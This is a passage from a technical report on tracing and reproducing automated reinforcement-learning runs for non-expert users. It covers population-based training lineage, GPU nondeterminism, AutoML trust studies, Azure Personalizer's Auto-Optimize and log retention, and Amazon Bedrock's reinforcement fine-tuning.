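The log of run A lists learning rates of 1.00, 1.00 and 2.56, but for the first two million steps run A was training a different network, which it then discarded. The winning network's schedule is spread over three logs, and a reader can reconstruct it only if the record shows, for every copy, which run copied which checkpoint, when, and how the settings changed. Real training histories are longer. *ARLBench* (Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues, 2024) states that most population-based methods change the settings 10 to 20 times in one training run.

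No single configuration reproduces such a policy. Jaderberg and colleagues found that the full method did better than training with only the final settings. The full schedule of settings may not be enough either, because runs also copy the weights of networks that happened to explore well. On one maze task, the full method scored 96, compared with 82 when runs copied only settings and 74 when they copied only weights.

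Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments, one on an Atari game, and found that all the final networks descended from a single initial one. Tracing the winner's ancestry makes its training easier to repeat. In the example, an engineer who has the starting weights, random states and copying events needs to rerun only the three ancestral segments, or 3 million of the 12 million steps. But the ancestry does not show how many rivals the winner beat, so an auditor who wants to judge selection bias still needs the scores from the other 9 million steps.

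Fixing the random seeds doesn't fix which runs copy from which, because the runs don't wait for one another. If the computer running D is slow one afternoon, C's score may have changed by the time D is due to copy a network, and D may copy B instead. The method already requires each run to save its checkpoints and scores where the others can read them, so the information needed to trace the copying is available at the time, but someone has to decide to keep it.

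Early choices can also remove candidates that would have done better later. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes population based training as greedy for this reason. At the dam, for example, controllers that quickly learn to meet demand could replace those that are still learning to keep space for floods. An operator who has only the surviving network couldn't tell that the others had existed.

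### Repeating a run exactly

Even with every seed and copying event, a rerun may produce a different network because computers round numbers, and the order of addition can change the rounded result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split large sums into parts and combine them in an order that can vary. *Verde* (2025) explains that results can therefore differ between GPU models, even from the same manufacturer, and that the arrangement of data in memory can change results on a single device.

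These errors are tiny at first, but they can grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of a network's initial weights led to a vastly different final model. RL adds another way for errors to grow, since a slightly different action leads to different training data. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports that a fixed seed did not guarantee identical results in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs thousands of robots at once on a GPU, because the order of operations could change between runs. The same project trained some networks on fixed data before the RL stage, and those runs were perfectly reproducible.

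Engineers can remove much of this variation, but doing so can slow computation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that one way of keeping the order of operations fixed slows matrix multiplication, the main calculation in neural networks, by about 20%. It also reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, made their whole training system deterministic. *CRIUgpu* (2025) mentions Megatron-LM, training software intended to produce identical checkpoints when run twice on the same hardware and software. *Verde* presents a library of operations that give the same result even on different hardware.

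A non-expert is unlikely to have any of this by default. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to turn on deterministic operations in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but warns that this can slow training and may not cover every operation. Renting a shared GPU adds another source of variation. According to *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026), results may depend on how the system divides the processor between customers, which the user cannot see or record.

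Exact repetition is useful because it lets an auditor compare digests. If a rerun produces a file identical to the installed controller, the record almost certainly contains everything needed to make that controller. A mismatch is much less informative on ordinary hardware, because it could mean that the record is false or that a GPU added some numbers in a different order.

### Repeating its performance

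A less demanding test is whether new runs perform as well as the old ones. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (Afzaal, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach as training several times and checking that the two sets of results overlap, with no statistically significant difference. That work used medical images, but the same comparison applies to RL.

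This test rarely finds a significant difference in small samples. If scores vary by 100 points from run to run, an auditor needs about 17 runs on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 100 points. A HalfCheetah search took 125 hours with ARLO, so 17 new searches would occupy one computer for three months. With three runs on each side, finding no significant difference would be very weak evidence that performance had not dropped.

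Large public datasets reduce the computation needed for some checks. For ARLBench, a benchmark for comparing tuners, Becktepe and colleagues trained 256 configurations with ten seeds each on every suitable combination of three algorithms and 21 tasks, more than 100,000 runs in total. They published the results, the code and the types of hardware. Other researchers can use the data to check how much performance varies with the settings and the seed, but not whether a rerun would produce the same network.

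Becktepe and colleagues found that when DQN learned to balance a pole on a cart, configurations with high scores were right next to configurations that almost failed, even after averaging over ten seeds. Eimer and colleagues had found that performance changed fairly smoothly with the settings. The results may differ because Eimer and colleagues varied one setting at a time around sensible defaults, while Becktepe and colleagues sampled complete configurations. Until somebody resolves the disagreement, a record should give exact values, because "a learning rate of about 0.001" could describe either a good controller or a useless one.

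Becktepe and colleagues also compared four tuners and often found no clear winner, especially for PPO. Testing a policy on new seeds is therefore a better guide to its quality than knowing which tuner was used.

Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, try to make tuning produce repeatable performance in the first place. Their tuner looks for the configuration x with the highest value of

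average return(x) − α · variance of return(x)

where α determines how strongly it penalises settings whose results vary between runs. It trains each configuration at least twice and keeps repeating it, up to 20 times, as long as it might still beat the best one so far. The extra runs therefore go mostly to promising candidates. Che and colleagues tested it on 19 combinations of algorithm and task, using stored results for 512 configurations with 50 seeds each. It ranked significantly better than a tuner that considers only the average, but not significantly better than an existing risk-aware method that trains every configuration just twice.

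For a non-expert who will train once and install the result, a reliable configuration may well be worth a slightly lower average. But the formula's ranking depends on the scale of the scores, which she could easily overlook. Suppose one configuration averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another averages 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.30. With α = 1, the first wins by 0.798 to 0.760. If a programmer divides all the scores by ten, the second wins, because the variances shrink a hundredfold while the averages shrink only tenfold. Che and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to scale, and also that the formula does not directly target the probability of failure. A record of such a search therefore needs both α and the units of the score, since changing either can change which controller is installed at the dam.

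## AutoML user studies: what people could see and what they did about it

A record of seeds, settings and rejected candidates helps only people who can access and understand it. Mussi and colleagues present the black box as a benefit to non-experts. Several research groups have asked AutoML users what they think. Most of these studies concern supervised learning, so they can only suggest what users of automated RL would experience.

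### Nineteen people who used AutoML at work

For *AutoML in The Wild*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people who had used AutoML at work. The interviews took place between May and July 2022 and averaged 45 minutes. The participants worked in fields such as healthcare, finance and technology, and about half used only in-house tools.

Two of them called AutoML a "double black-box", because machine learning was already hard to see into and automation added another layer. Sun and colleagues distinguish complaints about an opaque outcome, which keeps users from properly judging the model they receive, from complaints about an opaque process, which keeps them from seeing how the tool found it. For the dam operator, how the controller handles a wet May is a question about the outcome, and how many candidates it beat is a question about the process.

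A data scientist in healthcare found the outcome opaque because his tool reported only precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. A model that correctly flags one sick patient and misses a hundred others has perfect precision. Sun and colleagues found that most platforms explain only the finished model, for example by showing which inputs matter most, and not the process that produced it. The researchers suggest that vendors may regard their search methods as trade secrets or assume that ordinary users couldn't follow them.

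Participants found several ways to check the results themselves. The table applies their methods to the dam.

| What participants did | What it could show at the dam | What the operator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the results with an older model's | Days on which the new controller releases much more or less water | An older controller that she trusts |
| Followed the learning curves | Whether performance was still changing when training stopped | The curves, and practice in reading them |
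| Compared several searches | How much the controller depends on chance | Computing time, and access to each search |
| Drew their own charts | Which readings affect the releases most | The underlying data and some technical skill |

A software engineer at an insurance company used the first method for credit scores. Her team accepted the new scores if they were close to the existing model's and suspected a problem if they were far apart. The dam operator could do the same without knowing any machine learning. However, this check favours controllers that resemble the old one, so it would flag a controller that prevented floods in a new and better way, and pass one that repeated the old controller's mistakes.

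Learning curves are harder to interpret in RL because a rising return could mean that the controller has learned to manage a full lake, or only that it now keeps the lake from getting full.

Participants often drew charts for clients or managers, not to check the model themselves. The insurance engineer described the automatic charts as "ugly, not informative, and not easy to understand". Another participant said leaving out technical detail avoided confusing clients and made it harder for others to copy the company's idea. A chart can therefore make a model easier to understand while disclosing less about how it was made.

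None of these methods helps much if the user can't keep the model. One software engineer told Sun and colleagues that cloud-based AutoML does not let users export or download the model, because the provider treats its models as company property. Sun and colleagues don't name the service, and they list his own platform as in-house, so his account is hard to check. An operator in that position could still compare the model's releases with an older controller's while the service was running, but she couldn't keep a copy of the version in use on the day of a flood.

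Most of these users were not beginners: they had between 2 and 16 years of machine-learning experience, with a median of four. Even so, in their summary, Sun and colleagues list only nine of the 19 as using any of the methods in the table, and only two as tracking the search process. They observed that people with less expertise relied more on the platform's built-in features and were less likely to devise workarounds. This is plausible but tentative, since they also warn that their sample is not representative enough to compare groups.

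One researcher with limited coding experience used a less technical workaround. Her speech-recognition service kept turning "7 to 9" into "729", and she could not adjust it, so she asked the people in her study to say "7 to 9 in the morning" instead. That helped, but she still didn't know why the service made the mistake.

### Extra charts and willingness to deploy

In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) tested whether people trust an AutoML tool more if it shows them more information. They gave 20 students with some machine-learning experience packets of screenshots from AutoAI, an IBM product, which had produced four models for deciding loan applications. Each student reviewed a basic packet and an extended one, in random order. For half the students, the extended packet added charts of the training data; for the other half, it added a diagram of how the tool had created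 new inputs from existing ones.

| Measure | Basic packet | Extended packet |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Would deploy one of the models | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The packets were otherwise the same, including the measures of accuracy, so the students became much more willing to use models that had not improved. The charts may have answered reasonable questions about the data, but it is hard to say whether the students were right to change their minds, because the study had no correct answer about whether to deploy. Including a packet with a hidden fault would have shown whether the charts also helped people reject a bad model.

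Drozdal and colleagues measured understanding by asking students how much they agreed with statements such as "I understand how estimators are selected". They did not check whether the students could explain the selection correctly. Willingness to deploy correlated more strongly with trust (0.67) than with this self-rated understanding (0.38).

The same students then ranked 27 pieces of information by how important they were for trust. Performance measures came first, and the model's hyperparameters and how the tool chose them came last. Two students said hyperparameters would matter more in research than in building a loan model. Knowing how the tool created new inputs came 25th, although the diagram of that process had raised trust about as much as the charts of the data. People may therefore be poor judges of what affects their trust.

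The ranking is also a poor guide to what an RL record should contain. For example, a dam operator who ranked hyperparameters last would overlook the discount factor. None of the 27 cards mentioned random seeds or the number of candidates tried, so the exercise provides little evidence of how much people would value that information.

### Trust and understanding in the XAutoML study

In *XAutoML*, Zöller, Titov and colleagues (2023) included people with less technical knowledge. They asked 36 domain experts, data scientists and AutoML researchers to rank 24 pieces of information, and performance measures again came first. Domain experts were less interested than the others in the pipelines' structure and settings, mainly because they lacked the background to interpret them.

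Zöller and colleagues then built XAutoML, a tool that shows both outcomes and process. To explain a model, it trains a small decision tree to imitate the model's predictions and reports how closely the two agree. To explain the search, it replays the order in which the software tried different pipelines and plots the values it tested for each setting. The same 36 people first examined the ordinary output of an AutoML program and then explored the same results with XAutoML. After each stage, they rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

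| Statement, before → after | Domain experts | Data scientists | AutoML researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would trust a model built by AutoML | 2.74 → 3.89 | 2.85 → 4.12 | 3.00 → 4.22 |
| I understand what the model does | 3.05 → 4.32 | 2.77 → 4.42 | 3.11 → 4.11 |
| I have an idea of what happened during the search | 2.84 → 3.37 | 2.88 → 4.19 | 3.00 → 4.11 |

Trust rose by a similar amount in all three groups. But domain experts' sense of what had happened during the search rose by 0.53 points, compared with 1.31 for data scientists. Some domain experts also knew machine learning, so the gap may be wider for true non-experts. Zöller and colleagues report that people with little or no knowledge of machine learning gained only minor insights into the search. Some said they lacked the mathematics, and others weren't interested.

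All participants used XAutoML second, so part of the improvement may come from spending longer with the same results. Participants solved 96.2% of their tasks, but these mostly involved finding information in the tool, which people can do without understanding what that information implies.

Another result suggests that self-rated understanding can be misleading. The less people knew about machine learning, the more strongly they tended to agree that they understood what the proposed model did (a correlation of −0.33, barely significant with 36 people). When interviewers asked them to explain it, those with little knowledge repeated the goal of the exercise. At the dam, the equivalent would be answering "it prevents floods" when asked how the controller decides how much water to release.

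The study also contains better evidence that displays can help. Most domain experts quickly rejected the model that the AutoML program had recommended after looking at the decision tree and the performance figures. An AutoML researcher loaded a search from a system he was working with, noticed that it suddenly favoured very short pipelines, and later traced this to a programming error. The log file contained the same information, but with the display he spotted the problem in under two minutes. He knew how the search was supposed to behave, which a non-expert would not.

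### Later studies of trust and understanding

Users need to know when to trust a model and when not to, which *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) calls trust calibration. According to this review, studies with non-experts usually measure trust calibration, task performance, or self-reported trust and understanding. Higher reported trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it.

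*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) tested explanations in a machine-learning tool that requires no programming. Novices tended to trust the system more readily than experts did and rated the explanations more highly, while experts more often found them incomplete or lacking in detail. Novices, whom the explanations are meant to help, may therefore be less likely than experts to notice when an explanation leaves out something important.

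*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) had healthcare experts improve the data behind a model, either by hand or with automated help, and measured trust, perceived understanding and objective understanding separately. Objective understanding increased significantly in the manual group, but the two groups' gains did not differ significantly (p = 0.68), so the study doesn't show that people learn more by making the choices themselves. Some participants also said they trusted the predictions more after seeing a better data-quality score. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025) had people request models in ordinary language and measured speed, accuracy and usability. Those measures show whether people can obtain a working model, but someone could do well on all three without knowing how the software produced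 it.

### Studies of RL tools

User studies are less common in RL. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that only 55 of the 238 papers it covered tested their method with users.

*AutoDOViz* (Weidele, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest equivalent to the AutoML studies. Its tool helps people describe a decision problem, searches for RL algorithms and settings, and charts how the resulting policies behave. Thirteen data scientists at IBM tried it in 45-minute sessions, with a simulated bakery as one example. They completed 93.1% of the tasks correctly, sometimes with help from the interviewer.

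Most tasks involved operating the tool, reading its screens or explaining the simulated problem. All 13 participants could find and change a hyperparameter, but they did not have to say what the change would do to the policy. Nearly all of them also correctly interpreted charts of a policy's movements between states, which shows some understanding of its behaviour. The tasks did not cover why the search had ranked one policy above another.

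Weidele and colleagues report that the tool increased trust, but the evidence is weak. Before the session, nine participants said they would trust automated decision optimisation and four said they would not. Afterwards, nine expressed trust and four were neutral. The first question allowed only "yes" or "no", so the four who answered "no" may have been neutral from the start. One participant said they "couldn't even see what happens in the back end", but that the tool did "seem to inspire trust".

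*AutoRL X* (Franke, Weidele and colleagues, 2024) followed this with an open-source tool that can use ARLO to run the search. Its user study, on brain stimulation, compared how well people optimised electric fields through a simple interface with how RL policies behaved on the problem. This helps assess whether automated RL is useful for the task, but it doesn't test whether people understand how the software arrived at a policy.

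In *MyoInteract*, Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues (2026) worked with people closer to this report's definition of a non-expert. Their software trains simulated people with realistic arms and muscles to reach for buttons and other targets, so designers can try out an interface before testing it on real users. A designer places the targets, adjusts a suggested reward function and starts the training, which takes less than an hour. Sliders prevent invalid settings, and a simple mode hides the technical ones.

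In a workshop with 12 interaction designers, newcomers to this kind of RL set up, trained and assessed a simulated user in one session. They could watch videos of the result and see the success rate for each target. These displays also help diagnose problems. If overall success stops at 70%, one target may be out of reach, the reward may be wrong, or the training may have been too short, and a chart for each target helps tell these apart. But the software trains with a single algorithm, PPO, and does not search through other algorithms and settings, so the workshop could not show whether designers would understand such a search.

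None of these studies measures whether a non-expert understands an automated RL run, and no other published study appears to have done so. Researchers could ask the dam operator how many candidates her controller beat and whether another seed would probably have produced a similar controller. They could then check her first answer against the log and her second against repeated runs.

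## Azure Personalizer: a service that overwrote its own training settings

Checking what users understand about a run requires a log of it, and customers of a commercial service get only the logs the vendor provides. Azure Personalizer, a cloud service Microsoft announced in 2019, chose which article, offer or other content a website or app should show each visitor. Vowpal Wabbit's *ICML session page* (2019) states its goal as making RL accessible to everyone, "not just machine learning experts". Microsoft advertised that customers needed "two API calls" (requests from one program to another) and no expertise in machine learning.

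### Two calls and a contextual bandit

Suppose the editor of a local news site wants to put either a sport story or a politics story at the top of the page. When a reader arrives, the site makes a Rank call, which sends Personalizer the two stories, their features (such as topic and length) and the context (such as the time of day and the reader's device). Personalizer returns one story. The site shows it and makes a Reward call with a score from 0 to 1, for example 1 for a click. Microsoft's *How Personalizer works* explains that the service matches each reward to its ranking and updates the model. If no reward arrives within the waiting time the editor set, the service uses a default reward, normally zero.

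This kind of problem is called a contextual bandit. At each step the system receives a context x, chooses an action a, and gets a reward r for that action alone. The choice doesn't affect which context comes next. *The Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, a blog post about an earlier Microsoft system, describes the setting as RL without the credit assignment problem, which is working out which past action earned a later reward. On the news site, the story shown to one reader doesn't affect who arrives next, so the editor needs no discount factor, and training looks for the policy with the highest average reward. The dam is not a contextual bandit, because today's release changes tomorrow's lake level.

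The site still has to learn from its own choices, since it never finds out whether a reader who saw the sport story would have clicked on politics. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes how that earlier system, the Decision Service, handled this. In the simplest method, the system picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one the model favours. With two stories and ε = 0.2, the favourite appears 90% of the time and the other story 10%. The system logs the probability p of the action it chose, alongside the context, action and reward. An engineer can later use p to estimate how a different policy would have done.

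### Settings that Microsoft advised users not to touch

The editor decided which stories and features to send and how to score the outcome. He could also set the share of random choices, the interval between model updates and how many days the service kept its logs. Personalizer stored the algorithm and its hyperparameters in a single line of text called the learning settings. Microsoft told users that these "aren't intended to be changed" and warned that a change by someone who didn't understand them could invalidate the model. The same page gives a sample line but refers readers to the documentation of Vowpal Wabbit, the open-source program that trained the models, for its meaning. Microsoft's *Personalizer Client v1.1-preview.1*, a reference page for programmers, contains a second sample.

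| Setting | First sample | Second sample | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--cb_explore_adf` | Present | Present | Treats the task as a contextual bandit whose options have their own features |
| `--epsilon` | 0.2 | 0.2 | The share of random choices |
| `-l` | 0.001 | 0.5 | The learning rate |
| `--power_t` | 0 | 0.5 | How fast the learning rate shrinks (0 keeps it constant) |
| `--cb_type` | mtr | ips | How training corrects for seeing only the chosen option's reward |
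| `-q ::` | Present | Absent | Adds a feature for every pairing of the features sent |
| `--l1` | Absent | 0.0000001 | A penalty that pushes unimportant weights to zero |

Some of these settings matter a great deal to the editor. A shrinking learning rate makes the model less and less responsive to new events, which is a poor fit for news. Agarwal and colleagues reset the rate every day for the MSN home page and kept it constant for another publisher.

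The `-q ::` setting may matter most, though its name is the least informative. The Decision Service trained a linear model, which gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up. For an evening visit, the sport story's score would be the weight for "evening" plus the weight for "sport", and the politics story's would be "evening" plus "politics". The weight for "evening" raises both scores equally, so the same story ranks first at any time of day. With `-q ::`, the model also has a weight for "evening and sport" together, and can learn that people prefer sport after work. A linear model trained with the second sample, which lacks `-q ::`, would rank the stories identically for every reader unless the site sent combined features of its own. An editor who bought the service to personalise his page could not tell this from the setting's name.

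### How Auto-Optimize chose new settings

A new loop, Microsoft's term for one customer's running instance, began with default settings. Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology* says that these could give "moderate performance" and that tuned settings would do significantly better, but gives no measurements. A feature called Auto-Optimize tuned the settings. According to Microsoft, it was on by default for new loops, although still in public preview. It periodically searched for better learning settings, estimated how they would have performed on past data, and replaced the current ones if the new ones passed a test. It used the last two weeks of data if the site had sent more than about 20 megabytes in that time. Otherwise, it went further back, as far as the stored logs allowed.

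Estimating how untried settings would have performed is called offline evaluation. Agarwal and colleagues give the simplest formula, inverse propensity scoring, for a policy π and N logged events:

V(π) = (1/N) · Σ rₜ/pₜ, summed over the events where π(xₜ) = aₜ

The formula uses only the events in which the new policy would have made the choice that the reader actually saw. It divides each reward by the probability of that choice, so that rare choices count for more. Suppose the current settings favour sport for everyone, the new ones favour politics, and 1,000 readers have visited. Of the 900 who saw sport, 180 clicked, and of the 100 who saw politics, 30 clicked. The estimate for sport is 180/0.9/1,000 = 0.20, and for politics 30/0.1/1,000 = 0.30. (Real models choose differently for different readers, but the arithmetic is the same.)

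Auto-Optimize switched to new settings when both their estimated average reward and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval were higher than those of the current settings. The table applies this rule to the example using ordinary approximate intervals, then repeats it with the same click rates but half as many readers.

| Readers | Current settings (sport) | New settings (politics) | Result |
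|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 (0.174 to 0.226) | 0.30 (0.194 to 0.406) | 0.194 is above 0.174, so the settings change |
| 500 | 0.20 (0.163 to 0.237) | 0.30 (0.150 to 0.450) | 0.150 is below 0.163, so they stay |

Microsoft called its criteria strict and said that they drew on research into Seldonian algorithms, which are designed to limit the probability of harmful results. The rule blocks candidates with too little data, but it is more lenient than it sounds. When the two intervals are equally wide, the settings with the higher average also have the higher lower bound, so a lead of any size is enough. Even in the example with 1,000 readers, a 95% interval for the difference between the two policies runs from about −0.01 to 0.21, so the settings would change even though Politics could be slightly worse.

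The selection bias that inflates tuning scores also applies here. Agarwal and colleagues show that the width of confidence intervals that hold for K policies at once grows with √log(K/δ), where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Comparing 1,000 candidates instead of one makes each interval about 1.8 times as wide. With that correction, the lower bounds for 1,000 readers would be about 0.11 for politics and 0.15 for sport, and the switch would not happen. Microsoft's description of the criteria mentions no correction for the number of settings tried, and the summary of each run listed only the best settings found, the current ones and a baseline.

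Past clicks are also an imperfect guide to future ones, as Microsoft acknowledged. Agarwal and colleagues saw breaking news change the interests of many MSN readers at once. If the two weeks of data included an election, the editor might get settings that suited those weeks better than ordinary ones.

### What the editor could see

For each run, the editor could open a page showing when it took place, which period of data it covered, how the settings compared and whether they had changed. In Microsoft's example, the baseline has a reward of 0.20, shown as 100%, the current settings have 0.30 (150%), and the new settings have 0.40 (200%). Non-experts can follow this comparison without knowing what a learning rate is. The service kept up to 24 past runs, with settings that users could download or reapply, and offered more detailed reports.

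He could also run offline evaluations himself and export the current model and settings. For another report, called a feature evaluation, the service retrained a copy of the model while ignoring one feature at a time. If leaving out the time of day made no difference, the model hardly relied on it. Personalizer compares well on transparency, because the AutoML users whom Sun and colleagues interviewed often could not see the search process at all.

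Traceability depended much more on the customer. Microsoft warned on its Auto-Optimize page that the feature "will periodically overwrite Personalizer Learning Settings". Customers who needed an audit trail or backups could download the settings, fetch them with a program, or switch Auto-Optimize off. Customers who did none of these got the automatic changes without a permanent archive.

### Reconstructing one decision a year later

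Suppose a reader complains that one evening the site showed her a sponsored article about gambling. A year later, an auditor wants to know which model chose it and why. In the sample configuration in Microsoft's *Service Configuration*, Auto-Optimize runs every seven days, a new model goes into use every five minutes, and logs are kept for seven days. The table assumes that the site used those values throughout. The weekly schedule is the least certain of them, because Microsoft said elsewhere that the service determined the exact run times and that they would vary.

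| What the auditor needs | What the service still holds | What the site should have done |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's context and the articles on offer | Nothing, since the logs expired after a week | Copy the logs to its own storage |
| Whether the choice was random | Nothing, for the same reason | Keep the logged probabilities |
| The learning settings | Nothing, since 24 weekly runs cover less than six months | Export the settings after every change |
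| The model | Nothing, after about 105,000 later updates | Export every model, or keep everything needed to retrain it |
| What the reader saw | Only the choice that the service returned, until the log expired | Record the page as displayed |

The 24 runs would have had to be about 16 days apart to cover a full year. The last row of the table matters because other software can override the algorithm's choice. MSN's editors sometimes locked a story in place, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that many systems then log the editors' choice with the probability of the algorithm's choice. The operators of a site who pinned the gambling article by hand might blame the model, even though it had picked something else.

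Saving 105,000 models a year is possible but clumsy. An auditor could instead retrain the model, but would need the events in their original order, the settings for each period, the right version of the software and the date of every reset. Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop* explains that changing the share of random choices or the waiting time for rewards discarded the model and trained a new one on up to two days of data. The service's configuration had a field for the date of the latest edit, but none for earlier edits.

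The Decision Service was easier to trace. Agarwal and colleagues stored every trained model under a unique identifier and logged that identifier with each decision. They derived the seed for each random choice from the event's key and the application's identifier, so that anyone could repeat the draw. They also recorded every reset of the learning rate and the order in which the system learned from events. Early in the MSN project, they found the cause of a faulty model only once all of this was in place. They had not tested whether these methods still worked when training was spread over several machines.

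Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Personalizer* calls the models "volatile" and explains that the service kept overwriting them without automatically saving older ones. Yet Microsoft advertised that customers could validate results by reproducing them. Customers could plausibly use an offline evaluation to reproduce average rewards over a recent period, but they would have needed their own archive to reproduce a single decision from a year earlier.

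Offline evaluations offered a partial substitute, because each report included the models active at the time and their settings. A weekly report would capture one model in 2,016. If the site had kept the reader's request, an auditor could run it through the models saved before and after the decision. If both ranked the gambling article first, the missing model probably did too.

There are reasonable arguments against keeping every log, because records of what people read are sensitive even without names. Microsoft told customers not to send user identifiers. Deleting the logs after a week protects readers, but some laws require companies to keep records for months. Customers could choose a longer period or keep the logs indefinitely. They had reason to check their setting, because the privacy page gives the default as seven days in one place and says in another that data stays indefinitely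 if the customer specifies no period.

Storage and privacy don't explain the limit on old settings. The first sample is about 70 characters long, so a year of weekly versions would take up less than 4 kilobytes and contain no information about readers.

### Retirement and what customers could keep

Microsoft stopped allowing new Personalizer instances on 20 September 2023 and scheduled the service to retire on 1 October 2026, according to its *Personalizer frequently asked questions*. In *Alternative to Azure Personalizer AI service*, customer Siddharth Thevaril asked what he could use instead to recommend articles on his company's website. Microsoft's *How to manage model and learning settings* recommended moving to learning-loop, an open-source Microsoft project.

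Before the deadline, a customer could export the current model and settings, download the settings from the last 24 runs and save the evaluation reports. The service did not let customers open past logs directly, so they would have those logs only if they had been copying them to separate storage. Without those copies, they would have few records from years of use. Moving to other software would not recover models that the service had already overwritten.

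In the configuration, a retention value of −1 meant that the logs "will never be deleted", but the privacy page ties this to the life of the instance, and deleting the instance removed them. Indefinite retention is therefore less reassuring when a service closes. For a customer who needs records for an audit in 2030, keeping its own copy is much safer than relying on any setting inside the service.

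The exported settings are ordinary Vowpal Wabbit commands, so they remain readable and usable without Microsoft. An exported model file needs a compatible version of Vowpal Wabbit, which the customer should archive with it. Programmers could use Microsoft's *azure.ai.personalizer package* to request a signed copy of the model, but the option was off by default. A valid signature helps show that nobody has altered the file since its export. To link the file to a particular decision, an auditor would still need a log of when that model was in use.

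### Project Bonsai

Microsoft had a second RL product for people without machine-learning training, Project Bonsai, which it developed from the platform of Bonsai, a company it bought in 2018. Project Bonsai was closer to the dam example because it trained controllers for industrial equipment in simulators. Nagel (2018) reported in *Microsoft Acquires AI Startup Founded by Former Employees* that the platform chose the training model automatically, with no "tuning hyperparameters required". Microsoft said that Siemens specialists with no AI expertise had used it to train a model that calibrated a machine tool 30 times faster than the traditional approach. This result doesn't show whether the specialists understood how the platform had produced the model.

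In October 2023, Greener reported in *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* that Microsoft had closed Bonsai. Customers could install trained controllers on their own premises, so a factory may well have kept a working copy. If the simulator, the reward and the scores of rejected candidates existed only on the platform, the factory would have needed to export them before Bonsai closed.

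## Amazon Bedrock: reinforcement fine-tuning as a managed service

Personalizer recorded a result only for the one option it chose for each reader, not for the alternatives. A language model can answer the same question several times, and if a program can score the answers, training can compare them directly. Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) uses these comparisons to adapt a finished language model, called the base model, to a task by making its better answers more likely. Amazon has offered RFT as an automated service since December 2025.

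### Four answers to one complaint

Suppose a water company pays a customer £20 when the supply has been off for 12 hours, plus £10 for every further 12 hours. A developer at the company wants a model that reads complaints and works out the refund. The model is the policy, the complaint is the situation it responds to, and its answer is the action. One customer had no water for 36 hours, so the correct refund is £40.

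The service has the model answer this complaint four times, with some randomness so that the answers differ, and the developer's reward function scores each one. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares each score with the rest of the group. In the usual form of GRPO, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

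The table shows this for two reward programs. The first gives 1 for the right amount and 0 for anything else. The second also gives 0.8 for sound reasoning that ends in a wrong amount. *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), mentions such a score as an option.

| Answer | Reward, first program | Advantage | Reward, second program | Advantage |
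|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40, correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.21 |
| Right method, but £50 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | +0.77 |
| £20, counts only the first 12 hours | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Tells the customer to phone | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.99 |

Under the second program, training makes the £50 answer more likely because it scores above the group's average. That may help early on, when correct answers are rare. In a later group with three correct answers, the same answer would score below the average, and training would make it less likely. An auditor who finds the model overpaying customers would want to know which program the developer used.

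If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the complaint. This fits the advice in AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* to test the base model first. If its rewards are always zero, AWS recommends training on worked examples before RFT, and if they exceed 95%, RFT may be unnecessary. The guide names GRPO but gives no formula, and published variants differ, for example in whether they divide by the standard deviation.

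### What the customer supplies and what the service decides

Bedrock is the AWS service that gives customers access to AI models hosted by Amazon. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) announced the feature on 3 December for "everyday developers" without deep machine-learning expertise. At first it worked only with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. On 17 February 2026, AWS extended it to two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. AWS again said that customers would not need deep expertise (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026).

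The developer at the water company is a non-expert in a narrower sense than the dam operator, because he can write a program that checks a refund. A customer who can't program can instead choose another language model as a judge and write instructions for it.

| Choice | The customer | The service |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Supplies prompts, or logs of earlier requests to Bedrock | Converts the logs and drops prompts that are too long |
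| Reward function | Writes a program, or instructions for an AI judge | Runs it on the model's answers |
| Algorithm | Has no choice | Uses GRPO |
| Weights to train | Has no choice | Adds a small set of new weights and trains only those |
| Settings | May change up to eight for Nova | Fills in the rest |
| Stopping point | Sets the number of passes through the data | May stop sooner if progress levels off |

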